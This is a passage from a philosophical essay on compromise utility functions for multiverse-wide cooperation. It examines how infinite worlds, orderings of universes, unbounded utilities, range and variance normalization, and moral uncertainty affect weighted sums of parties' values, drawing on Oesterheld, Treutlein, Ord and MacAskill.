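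Correlated decisions seem to avoid the problem that a single agent can change only a finite amount of value, because someone whose decisions are correlated with those of infinitely many agents in effect decides for all of them. Oesterheld describes superrationality as a form of what Bostrom calls class action, in which each physical copy of the agent has a finite effect but the choice affects an infinite amount of value.

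A choice can save infinitely many more lives without changing the cardinal total. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, including Oesterheld and Treutlein, shows this with a choice between two boxes. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only B, and none if she expected the agent to take both. Infinitely many copies of the agent face the same choice. If they all take only B, each saves ten lives, and if they all take both boxes, each saves one. The cardinal total is the same either way, so an evidential decision theorist who compares totals would be indifferent. MacAskill and colleagues think this conclusion is wrong and add a principle for comparing infinite worlds.

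Class action makes the problem harder for most such principles. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that there are reasonable prospects for extending to infinite worlds the views that add up welfare. Many of the extensions let someone who can affect only a finite part of the universe reason as if only that part existed. Tarsney and Wilkinson also describe physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite predictable effects, which they think are improbable but raise substantial unresolved problems. A multiverse cooperator in an infinite world normally faces something very like an infinite effect. Her choice is evidence about infinitely many others, so the difference between cooperating and not cooperating is itself an infinite sum.

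Whether class action helps or worsens the problem, a question Oesterheld left open, therefore seems to depend on the rule for comparing worlds. Class action helps when the rule can't detect a finite change, as when policies are ranked by value per universe, but it complicates rules that already can.

### Value per universe

Suppose there are n universes and utilities add up across them, as in Treutlein's model. Sort the universes into types according to what their agents can do. Let pₜ be the share of universes that are of type t, and let vₜ be what a party gets from one such universe under a given policy. The party's utility is then

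n × (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …).

Dividing by n doesn't change which policy is best, since n is the same for all of them. What remains is the party's average value per universe, with each type counted according to how common it is. If the shares settle down as n grows, the average has a limit even though the total does not. (This calculation is illustrative, as are the later ones that carry no author's name.)

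The exchange between Alice and Bob can still benefit both when there are infinitely many universes. Suppose half of all universes contain an agent like Alice, with 10 units to spend, and half contain an agent like Bob, with 5. If they all spend everything on their own values, Alice's values get 5 per universe and Bob's about 1.58. If they all count Bob's utility twice, these figures rise to 5.5 and 2. But if nine universes in ten are like Alice's, the same weights reduce what her values get from 9 to 7.5, so she would do better without the compromise. With these weights, both sides gain only if universes like hers make up between about 37 and 60 per cent of the total.

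On this measure a single good deed is still worth nothing, because its effect on the average is its value divided by n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. A class of correlated agents can raise the average. If one universe in a thousand contains an agent who faces the two boxes, and all of these agents save ten lives instead of one, the average rises by 9/1000.

Treutlein's assumption of separability excludes a party that cares about average welfare, but such a party is easier to include if there are infinitely many universes. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), average utilitarians who can affect only a finite part of an infinite world should value each life by its welfare minus the average in the background population. Ten new people with welfare 4 then count for 10 × (4 − 2) = 20 if the background average is 2, and for −40 if it is 8. Finite changes don't move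 the background average, so contributions from different places add up, though a correlated class that fills a fixed share of the universes could shift the average. The background average requires relative frequencies to make sense in an infinite population, which the paper calls plausible, "though far from indisputable".

Measuring value per universe leaves some parties with nothing. The Riemann party wants only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the value of that proof averaged over n universes is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows. The same happens to goods that occur infinitely often but ever more rarely. If a good exists only in universes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the first n universes contain about √n instances, and √n/n also goes to zero. Someone could destroy all of them without changing the average. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, compares an ordinary infinite sum to a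 camera whose sensor is washed out by a bright scene. Taking an average is like putting a dark filter over the lens, which removes the glare but hides the detail in the shadows.

### Relisting the universes

To average over the first n universes, we must put them in order, numbering them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If policy A does one unit of good in every second universe and policy B does one unit in every third, A averages 1/2 unit per universe and B averages 1/3.

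Now let each even number that isn't divisible by 3 trade places with an odd multiple of 3. Universe 2 trades with 3, 4 with 9, 8 with 15, 10 with 21, and so on.

| Place in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list: universe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Policies that do good there | – | A | B | A | – | A, B | – | A | B | A | – | A, B |
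| Second list: universe | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 21 | 11 | 12 |
| Policies that do good there | – | B | A | B | – | A, B | – | B | A | B | – | A, B |

On the second list, B does good in every second universe and A in every third, so B is now the better policy, even though both lists contain the same universes and each policy does the same things in them.

The terms of a compromise depend on the list in the same way. If there are infinitely many universes like Alice's and infinitely many like Bob's, one list can alternate them and another can put nine like Alice's before each one like Bob's. The weights that benefit both of them on the first list harm Alice on the second. Universes that never interact have no obvious order, and agents who cannot talk to one another cannot agree on one. At best they can hope that others who think like them will find the same list natural.

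### Expanding regions

Within a single infinite space, value can be added up in order of location. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* presents a view called expansionism, which adds up local value over larger and larger regions. One world is better than another if its total eventually exceeds the other's and stays higher as the regions grow. The paper requires the order to be both natural and essential, and argues that only position in space and time qualifies.

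MacAskill and colleagues adopt a rule of this kind, Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan's Catching Up, with regions centred on the agent. To compare acts as well as worlds, they use Frank Arntzenius's version, which replaces the value in each region with its expected value. In a region with m copies of the agent, taking one box saves 10m lives and taking both saves m, so taking one box is better. Some agents may be anti-correlated, meaning they tend to do the opposite of what she does. Taking one box is still better as long as correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones in every region beyond a certain size.

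This rule counts the goods that averaging loses. If two worlds are identical except that one contains an extra proof, that world's total value is higher by 1 in every region large enough to include the proof.

But the rule makes it matter where people live. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that the rule conflicts with a Pareto principle about persons (as opposed to parties): if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone has at least as much welfare in the first, then the first is at least as good. Suppose we rearrange the people in each possible outcome so that the people saved by anti-correlated agents are closer to the agent than the people saved by correlated agents. Nobody's welfare changes, so by Pareto each rearranged world is as good as the original, but the rule now recommends taking both boxes.

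Giving up the rule also creates a problem, because Amanda Askell (2018) showed that Pareto and some other very plausible assumptions together imply that many infinite worlds are incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to people who want to avoid this incomparability. A compromise faces a similar problem. Parties that care about people but not about where they live will object to a ranking by location, but Harsanyi's theorem requires the compromise to be able to compare any two gambles.

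The choice of centre can also set cooperating agents against each other. Suppose inhabited places lie in an endless row, and an act does one unit of good at every place to the right of a landmark and one unit of harm at every place to its left. An agent five places to the right of the landmark adds up the value within r places of her. Once r is greater than 5, her region contains r + 5 places with good and r − 5 with harm, so her total is 10. An agent five places to the left gets −10. They follow the same rule and know the same facts, but the first should perform the act and the second should prevent it, however far they look. Their totals differ because they use different centres, but their averages both approach zero as the region grows.

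A landmark that everyone recognized could serve as a common centre, but Ord points out that physical space is widely thought to have no privileged origin. And if the universes aren't parts of a single space, there are no regions to expand.

### Hyperreal totals

Ord uses the hyperreals, which include all the real numbers along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each can be constructed from an endless sequence of reals. To evaluate a list of universes, we take the running totals of value after one universe, two, three and so on. If every universe contributes one unit, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls the number they represent ω. If every universe contributes two units, the total is 2ω. Policy A comes to about ω/2 on the first list and policy B to about ω/3. The good that exists only in universes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on comes to about √ω, which is infinite but smaller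 than any fixed fraction of ω. One extra proof adds exactly 1. The weights in a compromise matter again, since λ₁ × ω/2 + λ₂ × ω/3 depends on both.

These totals still depend on the order in which the universes are listed. On the second list, A is worth about ω/3 and B about ω/2. Ord accepts that rearranging infinitely many items can change the total, and notes that no ranking can avoid this if it always prefers what is better somewhere and worse nowhere. Adding an empty universe can also change the total. If the universes contribute 1, 2, 3, … units, the total is ω(ω + 1)/2. Putting a lifeless universe at the head of that list lowers the total by ω, although everybody's life is the same as before.

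Even a shared list wouldn't settle every case. Suppose the universes contribute 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, so that the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and for any set of positions, either that set or its complement must count as large. If the odd positions are large, the total is ω/2 + 1/2, and if the even positions are large, it is −ω/2. A consistent choice of large sets, called a free ultrafilter, exists if we assume the axiom of choice, but nobody can specify one in finitely many words. Agents who cannot communicate therefore have no way to settle on the same one, and a finite message wouldn't help.

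Ord prefers to assert only what is true on every ultrafilter. Agents who did the same would need to agree only on a common list. One list of contributions would then be better than another exactly when its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, so some pairs would have no ranking. Ord cites results by William Zame, Luc Lauwers and Ram Sewak Dubey which imply that any ranking that prefers every improvement, and that doesn't change when finitely many items trade places, is either incomplete or depends on the axiom of choice.

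Ord's method also cannot evaluate an act with infinitely many possible outcomes, each with an infinite total over the universes. The act's expected value is an infinite sum of hyperreals, and the method covers only infinite sums of real numbers. Ord lists this among the theory's unsolved problems. Parties to a compromise in an infinite multiverse could use his totals for gambles with finitely many outcomes, by multiplying each total by its probability and adding the results, but the St Petersburg game would need a further extension of the method.

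### Measures with a finite total

Alternatively, each universe can have a measure, with all the measures adding up to 1, such as 1/2 for the first universe, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. A party that scores universes from 0 to 1 then has a weighted total between 0 and 1. Listing the universes in a different order doesn't change this total as long as each universe keeps its measure.

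*listening to pascal muggers*, a forum post, suggests what such a measure could represent. Reality contains a fixed amount of "reality fluid", which is spread more widely in a bigger universe. When a quantum coin toss splits a person into two versions, each is half as real. If each were still fully real, anyone about to eat an ice cream should first look at a hundred random quantum digits, so that 10¹⁰⁰ versions could enjoy one each.

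If the universes can be listed as first, second, third and so on without end, a measure like this must give some of them more weight than others. Equal positive measures would add up to infinity, and measures of zero would add up to zero. Quantum theory assigns weights to its branches that physicists anywhere could calculate, so agents who never meet might all use those weights. For universes that aren't branches of one quantum state, agents might give more measure to universes with simpler descriptions, but how simple a description is depends on the language used.

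The parties don't need a common measure, however. Each can have its own as part of its utility function, and the resulting totals are finite numbers that a compromise can add. Suppose there are two universes, each with resources to satisfy one party. The first party gives them measures 3/4 and 1/4, and the second gives them 1/4 and 3/4. If each party gets the universe it cares about more, both have a utility of 3/4, whereas sharing each universe equally would give them only 1/2. The parties do need to know one another's measures. Compromise is harder for parties with infinite totals on different lists, because nothing obvious determines how much one party's ω is worth in terms of the other's. Ord himself says that we lack a principled reason for choosing ω as the unit.

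Some theories make value shrink with distance from the agent. MacAskill and colleagues say in a note that these theories aren't leading contenders. Such theories would also undermine much of the reason to cooperate. The suffering reducer and the art lover can each give up 1 unit at home to produce 100 for the other. If value halves with each step between universes and they are seven steps apart, those 100 units are worth 100/128 to the recipient, which is less than the unit she gave up. Agents with the same ideals in different places would also have different utility functions, so a single party would split into many.

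A finite measure yields a finite total only if local values don't grow too fast. If the kth universe has measure 1/2ᵏ and contains 2ᵏ happy lives, each universe contributes 1 and the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, is infinite. The St Petersburg paradox involves the same series, with coin tosses instead of universes.

### The fastest-growing party

Suppose now that the parties have a common list and don't use a finite measure. Compare three of them as the number of universes, n, increases. The Riemann party gets at most 1, however many universes there are. A counting party gains one unit for every universe where people flourish, so it gets up to n. A variety party gains one unit for every pair of universes with different music, so it gets up to n(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly as n²/2. (Its utility isn't additively separable. A separable party whose universes contribute 1, 2, 3, … units grows at the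 same rate.)

Let the Riemann party have a weight of a billion, the counting party a thousand and the variety party 1. Their largest possible contributions to the compromise function are:

| Universes | Riemann party | Counting party | Variety party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁹ | 10⁵ | 4,950 |
| 10,000 | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | about 5 × 10⁷ |
| 1 million | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | about 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 billion | 10⁹ | 10¹² | about 5 × 10¹⁷ |

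The Riemann party dominates the sum with a hundred universes, but the variety party accounts for more than 99 per cent of it with a million. Different weights would change only the number of universes needed for the variety party to dominate. Suppose a policy eliminates the counting party's total and raises the variety party's by a tenth of one per cent of its maximum. With n universes, the gain is about n²/2,000 and the loss is 1,000n, so the compromise favours the policy once there are more than about two million universes. If there are infinitely many, the variety party's hyperreal total is about ω²/2, which exceeds every finite multiple of ω. Its music then outweighs flourishing much as an infinitely superior good would, although no party ranks any good as infinitely superior. If another party valued every trio of universes, its total would grow as n³/6 and it would dominate the variety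 party.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar problem between two moral theories. Suppose we set the scales of total and average utilitarianism so that both give the same value to an extra unit of welfare in a world with one person. In a world with n people, giving everyone an extra unit of welfare is then n times as valuable on the total view as on the average view. Anyone unsure between the theories would generally follow the total view, and some philosophers take this as a reason to reject this way of comparing them.

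Their own argument also relies on one side's stakes outgrowing the other's. They say that an altruist who is unsure between causal and evidential decision theory should usually act on the evidential theory, because correlated agents multiply the stakes on that theory alone. The evidential stakes grow without limit as one considers larger regions of an infinite world, while the causal stakes stay the same, so any non-zero credence in evidential decision theory is enough. They defend this comparison partly by pointing out that it doesn't always favour the evidential theory. If an agent's only correlated counterpart is an evil twin who gives half as much to an anti-charity, the evidential stakes are lower than they would be without him. In a large multiverse, the counting party has no comparable protection against the variety party and wins only when the variety party has little or nothing at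 stake.

An additive party's total can sometimes grow faster if the universes are listed in a different order. If one unit of a good exists in each of universes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and none exists elsewhere, the total over the first n universes is about √n. If the list is reordered so that those universes take every second place, the total is about n/2. The party that values this good therefore has a motive to favour the second list, and other parties have a motive to resist it. The variety party's total is the same on any list if no two universes have the same music.

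Averaging doesn't make the three parties' totals comparable either. As n grows, dividing every total by n takes the Riemann party's to 0, keeps the counting party's at 1 or below, and lets the variety party's grow without limit. Dividing by n² keeps the variety party's at 1/2 or below but takes the other two to 0. Weighting universes by a finite measure would bound all three totals if the variety party valued each pair by the product of the two universes' measures, but the counting party would have to accept that doubling the number of flourishing universes may add nothing. One could instead divide each party's total by its own rate of growth (1, n or n²), but the variety party's weight would then have to shrink relative to the counting party's as n increased, and in an infinite multiverse no positive real number would be small enough.

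## What a weight can and cannot do for an unbounded party

In an infinite multiverse, the variety party swamped the others because its total grew faster than theirs. An unbounded party can also swamp the others in a single universe, with gambles that have only two possible outcomes. Every expected utility in such gambles is finite, and Harsanyi's theorem applies in full.

### Any positive weight is too large

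Suppose one party, such as the life-counters, has a utility u with no upper limit, and all the other parties have bounded utilities. The weighted sum of the others' utilities is then bounded too. Let R be the difference between that sum's highest and lowest possible values, which is the most the others together can gain or lose. Let λ be the unbounded party's weight.

The compromise has two options. One is a sure outcome b, worth u(b) to the unbounded party. The other is a gamble that yields a prize x with probability p and otherwise leaves that party with 0. Choosing the gamble changes the party's expected utility by p × u(x) − u(b) and costs the others at most R. The compromise therefore prefers the gamble whenever λ × (p × u(x) − u(b)) is greater than R, which is the same as

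u(x) > (u(b) + R/λ)/p.

The right-hand side is finite as long as λ and p are above zero, and u exceeds every finite number for some outcome. So there is always a prize large enough. (This proof is elementary and follows no particular author. The calculations below that carry no author's name are likewise illustrative.)

Suppose the other party is the Riemann party, whose utility has a range of 1, and both parties have a weight of 1. The sure outcome is a proof and no happy lives. If the gamble succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰, any prize above 10²⁰ lives outweighs the proof in the compromise. Halving the life-counters' weight raises the threshold to 2 × 10²⁰ lives, and cutting the weight to a billionth raises it to 10²⁹.

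An agent is fanatical if it would give up any sure finite good for an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently great one. Life-counters who maximize expected lives are fanatical, and whether that is a mistake is disputed. A compromise that gives them any positive weight is also fanatical, and it risks what the other parties value. A party whose utility has no lower limit has the same effect, because the compromise will sacrifice everything the bounded parties value to avert a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible disaster.

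The argument depends on choosing the prize after the weight is fixed. If the parties know the largest possible prize in advance, they can choose a weight to suit it. For example, if no act can create more than 10³⁰ lives, a weight below 10⁻³⁰ ensures that no gamble on lives outweighs a guaranteed proof. But at that weight, a trillion guaranteed lives count for less than a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of a proof.

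Weights keep more of their usual role between two unbounded parties. If one party counts lives and another counts works of art, the ratio of their weights determines how many works of art are worth one life. Either party can still find a prize that outweighs everything the Riemann party cares about.

### Scaling by the range

Range normalization could set the weight by a general rule instead of a guess about the largest prize, but it works only for bounded utilities. It scales every party's utility so that its worst possible outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. If a bounded utility approaches a limit without reaching it, the limit takes the value 0 or 1. Oesterheld points out in a footnote that no bounded function represents the same preferences as an unbounded utility. Rescaling an unbounded utility or adding a constant to it leaves it unbounded.

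One could cut off the largest prizes and normalize what remains. Suppose the life-counters' prospects are a St Petersburg game in happy lives that ends after 40 tosses and yields none if every toss lands tails. The outcomes then range from 0 to 2⁴⁰ lives (about 1.1 × 10¹²), so one life gets a weight of about 10⁻¹².

Scaling by the standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically lie from their average, is less severe. The average squared prize is 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2⁴⁰, or about 2.2 × 10¹². Subtracting the square of the average prize, 40² = 1,600, gives the variance. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.5 million, so one life has a weight of about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

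| Tosses allowed | Range | Standard deviation | Weight of a life, by range | Weight of a life, by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 44 | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻² |
| 20 | about 10⁶ | about 1,450 | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 40 | about 10¹² | about 1.5 × 10⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Each toss added to the cut-off halves the first weight and divides the second by about 1.4, so both go to zero as the cut-off rises. The life-counters then have almost no influence on ordinary choices. Suppose the compromise can either create a billion happy lives or raise the chance of a proof by one percentage point. Under range normalization with a cut-off of 40 tosses, the lives add about 0.0009 to the weighted total and the better chance of a proof adds 0.01, so the compromise chooses the proof over the lives.

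Oesterheld's objections to range normalization concern bounded parties. If a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences get equal weight, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and receives little in return. Even with equal resources, one party can gain little. He imagines an agent who cares above all about a state of the world that is hardly ever attainable, and another who sorts all states into good and bad and can nearly always make a good one more likely. After range normalization, most choices change the first agent's utility by a tiny fraction of a unit and the second's by a large fraction, so the compromise mostly serves the second, and the first may have no reason to join. A life-counter with a high cut-off is in the same position as the first agent, because the outcome that sets its scale is almost never attainable.

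Oesterheld suggests, as an informal rule for compromising, that agents with rare opportunities should perhaps get disproportionate attention when an opportunity arises. That seems reasonable for a bounded party, but for the life-counters, a rare opportunity may be a 10⁻²⁰ chance of an enormous prize, and giving it disproportionate attention would bring back fanaticism.

### Equal voting power

Oesterheld calls variance normalization, which scales utilities by their standard deviation so that all have the same variance, a promising line of research. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend it as the best way to give every party an equal say. They mostly discuss moral theories, but they intend the arguments to cover people's utilities too, and they mention a possible use in reaching an equitable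 agreement between people whose utilities cannot be compared.

One argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose a group is choosing between options A and B, and one party prefers A by an amount d. Giving that party a tiny amount of extra weight changes the decision only if the others favour B by less than the extra weight times d. If we know nothing about what the others want, the chance of such a near-tie is proportional to d. When the extra weight does change the decision, the party gains d, so its expected benefit is proportional to d².

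The expected benefit a party gets from extra weight is proportional to d², where d is the size of the difference in its utility between two options. A party that cares ten times as much about the choice therefore gets a hundred times the expected benefit from the same extra weight. Averaged over all the pairs of options that may come up, d² is proportional to the variance of the party's utility, so to make extra weight equally valuable to everyone, we have to scale all the utilities to the same variance. If we counted only the chance of tipping the decision, and not how much the party gains, we would average d instead and equalize the mean absolute difference between options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer equalizing the variance because a party cares about what it wins as well as how often it wins.

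Their theorem requires assumptions about ignorance that Treutlein calls relatively strong, for example that relabelling the options makes no difference to the probabilities. It also requires the expected benefit to be finite. The average over decisions can be infinite even if each decision involves finitely many options. Suppose a party faces choices in which 2ᵏ lives are at stake with probability 1/2ᵏ. The average of the squared stakes is 2 + 4 + 8 + …, so there is no finite variance to equalize.

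An unbounded utility can still have a finite variance if large outcomes are improbable enough. For example, if the number of lives is N with probability 1/2ᴺ, the variance is 2. Variance normalization then gives each life a weight of about 0.7, whereas range normalization gives no answer. The domination proof applies to that weight as to any other. In practice the bounded parties are safe as long as the assumed probabilities are right, because an offer of 10²⁰ lives at odds of 10⁻²⁰ is then extremely unlikely. If such an offer turns up anyway, the weight does not protect them.

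A utility can have a finite expectation but an infinite variance. Suppose a party's utility is the number of lives, which is 2ᵏ with probability 3/4ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected number is 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + … = 3. But each term in the average of the squares is 4ᵏ × 3/4ᵏ = 3, so the variance is infinite. An ordinary weighted sum can include this party, but variance normalization can't assign it a positive weight.

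As the cut-off rises in the truncated St Petersburg game, variance normalization makes ordinary numbers of lives count for too little and the top prize for too much. Suppose the Riemann party expects a proof with probability 1/2. Its utility has a standard deviation of 1/2, so its weight is 2. With a cut-off of 100 tosses, a billion lives count for less than a millionth of a unit, while one extra percentage point of probability for a proof counts for 0.02, so the life-counters easily lose a choice between the two. But their top prize of 2¹⁰⁰ lives is worth about 8 × 10¹⁴ units, so the compromise would give up a certain proof for a 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance of that prize. Range normalization prevents this by capping the top prize at 1, but it makes ordinary numbers of lives count for far less.

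### Whose probabilities, and when

The variance depends on how probable each outcome is, so the parties need a common probability distribution. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before learning anything about her situation, but agents in different universes may have different priors. They reply that disagreement about probabilities already prevents a group's preferences from being both coherent and responsive to unanimity, so variance normalization adds no new problem. This is true for bounded parties, but for an unbounded party, a small disagreement about how fast probabilities fall as utilities become more extreme can determine whether the variance is finite, and so whether the party gets a positive weight.

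Normalizing afresh for each decision, using only the options at hand, is simpler and keeps the range finite whenever those options have finite utilities. But MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that it leads to circular choices. Their example involves moral theories, but it also works with three parties whose shares in the compromise are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first ranks C above B above A, the second A above C above B, and the third B above A above C. When only two options are available, normalizing gives each party's favourite a 1 and the other a 0, so the decision is a weighted vote. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. No utility function can represent these choices. The method also gives a party's trivial preferences as much weight as its urgent ones.

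Updating the weights as the agents learn more also has a drawback. In Oesterheld's example, two agents will each control a distant machine that makes a single flavour of cake, as yet unknown. One values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each can send some cake to herself or 20 per cent more to the other. If they keep equal weights, all the cake goes to whoever likes the flavour better. If they recalculate the weights once they know the flavour, as variance normalization requires, each sends the larger amount to the other, whatever the flavour.

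Suppose the flavours are equally likely and the smaller amount is one unit. Before the flavour is known, each agent can expect 2.2 units of utility if the weights stay fixed, 1.8 if they are recalculated and 1.5 if nobody cooperates. Both agents therefore do better by committing to fixed weights beforehand, although one of them will end up with nothing. Recalculation would be especially bad for the life-counters, because learning that a larger prize was possible would increase their variance and reduce the weight of every life.

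### An equal say and a share of the gains

Equal influence doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits. Oesterheld therefore proposes requiring equal gains, meaning that adopting the compromise function must raise every party's expected utility by the same amount. He admits that this is underspecified. Gains could be measured against no compromise at all or against a compromise that leaves out one party, and a party that contributes more resources should probably gain more. Equal gains also assume a common scale for the parties' utilities. Oesterheld thinks a mistake about the scale would do less harm here than in a plain sum of utilities, because everyone would still gain something.

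If the parties must gain equally, how much an unbounded party can gain depends heavily on the common scale. The Riemann party can never gain more than 1, so the life-counters could gain at most one expected life if one unit is one life, and at most 10²⁰ if one unit is 10²⁰ lives. If the life-counters' expected utility is infinite with and without the compromise, their gain is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so the equal-gains requirement can't be applied.

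There may also be no weight that produces equal gains. Suppose an otherwise idle resource can either settle the Riemann hypothesis or provide a 10⁻²⁰ chance of creating 10⁴⁰ lives. If the Riemann party's weight is 1, the resource goes to the life-counters whenever their weight is above 10⁻²⁰ per life, for an expected gain of 10²⁰ lives, and to the Riemann party whenever it is below. The other party gains nothing in either case. The options tie only at exactly 10⁻²⁰, where a lottery between them could give both parties a share. Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist when the parties' expected utilities change continuously with the weights, but here they jump.

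Treutlein rejects variance normalization because it can make a party worse off than it would be without a compromise. In his example, two players have two acts each, and each player's total utility is the sum of the utilities from the chosen acts. The table lists the acts and their utilities, and adds a further act, c₂, to his example.

| Act | Utility for player 1 | Utility for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
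| Player 1 chooses a₁ | 0 | −3 |
| Player 1 chooses b₁ | −1 | 0 |
| Player 2 chooses a₂ | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 chooses b₂ | −3 | 2 |
| Player 2 chooses c₂ (added) | 1.5 | 1 |

Without c₂, self-interested players choose a₁ and a₂, and each gets 0. Treutlein treats the four possible combinations as equally likely. Each player's squared deviations from their average utility then add up to 10, so variance normalization gives the players equal weights. The sum of their utilities is highest when they choose b₁ and a₂, which gives player 2 a utility of 3 but leaves player 1 with −1, less than the 0 player 1 would get by staying out.

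The added act c₂ lets both players gain from a compromise, since b₁ and c₂ together give player 1 a utility of 0.5 and player 2 a utility of 1. Without c₂, no combination gives player 1 more than 0, so he has nothing to gain, whereas Treutlein elsewhere assumes that every player can gain. Even with c₂, dividing the players' utilities by their standard deviations over the six combinations, about 1.94 and 1.71, still makes b₁ and a₂ the best pair and leaves player 1 with −1. If player 1's utility instead counted twice as much as player 2's, the compromise would be b₁ and c₂, and both would gain.

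Removing b₂ from the list turns player 1's loss into a gain, even though nobody would choose b₂, since it is worse for both players than a₂. Without b₂, the standard deviations are about 0.90 and 1.80, so variance normalization makes player 1's utility count exactly twice as much as player 2's, and both players gain.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, notes that this sort of dependence is unavoidable. According to the post, a normalization that always leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome and doesn't make one party a dictator can be neither independent of irrelevant alternatives nor immune to lying. The post says the search for a principled rule that scales each utility function separately has, in a certain sense, failed.

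Treutlein would reverse the procedure by having the parties first pick an outcome that benefits everyone, for example with a bargaining rule such as Nash's, and then work out which weights lead to it. Every Pareto-optimal outcome in his model maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, so such weights always exist. The weights depend on what the parties can achieve and on how they would fare without a deal, and the spread of their utilities determines neither.

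### Moral theories with enormous stakes

The same sums appear in the literature on moral uncertainty, which is about what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. The philosopher Jacob Ross and others have defended a common proposal, which is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. One multiplies the strength of each theory's reasons for an act by one's credence in that theory, then adds the results. Credences replace the weights used in a compromise, and theories with high stakes can outweigh all the others.

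MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate this with someone who is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism. She gives her remaining credence, one in a million, to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the theories agree about the value of a life, a lie is as bad in expectation as losing 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁴ lives. She should then refuse to lie even to save billions of people, a conclusion the authors call perverse. An unbounded theory would make the problem worse, because no credence above zero would be small enough to prevent it.

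Normalization helps in some of these cases. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) considers someone who can either save a hundred lives or cure one other person's headache. She is almost certain of utilitarianism but has 0.01 per cent credence in a view on which there is no fact about how one person's wellbeing compares with another's. One way to represent that view numerically assigns a trillion to curing the headache and 1 to saving the lives. If utilitarianism assigns a million to saving the lives, curing the headache has the higher expected value, about 10⁸ against 10⁶. Once both theories are scaled to the same variance over the available options, the stakes are about equal on each, so her much higher credence in utilitarianism favours saving the lives. *Moral Uncertainty* concludes that fanaticism is not an insuperable problem for its account, but doesn't claim to have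 resolved it completely.

Range normalization can make a different theory dominate. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. She has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that forbids all lies and treats nothing as worse than a lie. Range normalization makes a lie under the absolutist theory as bad as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism, so Sophie must tell the truth. This would hold even if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million. A theory that sorts acts into permitted and forbidden thus has a great advantage over one with a long scale, as did the agent in Oesterheld's example who sorted all states into good and bad.

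The two cases differ in how the numbers are set. A credence is a belief, so it should depend on evidence and argument. Sophie cannot lower her credence in absolutism just because she dislikes what follows from it, and setting it to zero would mean being certain that the theory is false. The parties to a compromise set weights by agreement, so they may lower the life-counters' weight to 10⁻³⁰, or exclude them altogether, without implying that happy lives matter any less than the life-counters think.

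Some philosophers might also object to equal say because fairness is owed to people, not theories. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss this objection and disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. If one theory truly has higher stakes than another, rescaling it to give both equal say misrepresents those stakes. The objection has less force against a compromise, because its parties include agents who can be treated unfairly, and because there may be no fact about whose utilities are larger that rescaling could misrepresent.

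Those agents can also refuse to take part, whereas a moral theory cannot withdraw from Sophie's deliberations even when it loses every decision. Life-counters whose weight is close to zero would do better on their own, because in the compromise they would devote resources to other parties' values and get almost nothing in return. If the Riemann party agrees to a larger weight for happy lives, it may have to give up a guaranteed proof for a gamble that will almost surely produce nothing. It has reason to join only if it expects such gambles to be rare enough, or the help it gets in ordinary choices to be valuable enough, to make up for that risk.

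## Bounding utilities or ignoring small probabilities

Multiplying an unbounded utility by a weight leaves it unbounded, so some prize will always outweigh everything the other parties value. A compromise could instead pass the party's utility through a function that levels off, such as

f(u) = u/(1 + u),

which works for utilities of zero or more. It turns 1 into 0.5, 9 into 0.9 and 999 into 0.999, and it never reaches 1. (The calculations below that carry no author's name are illustrative.)

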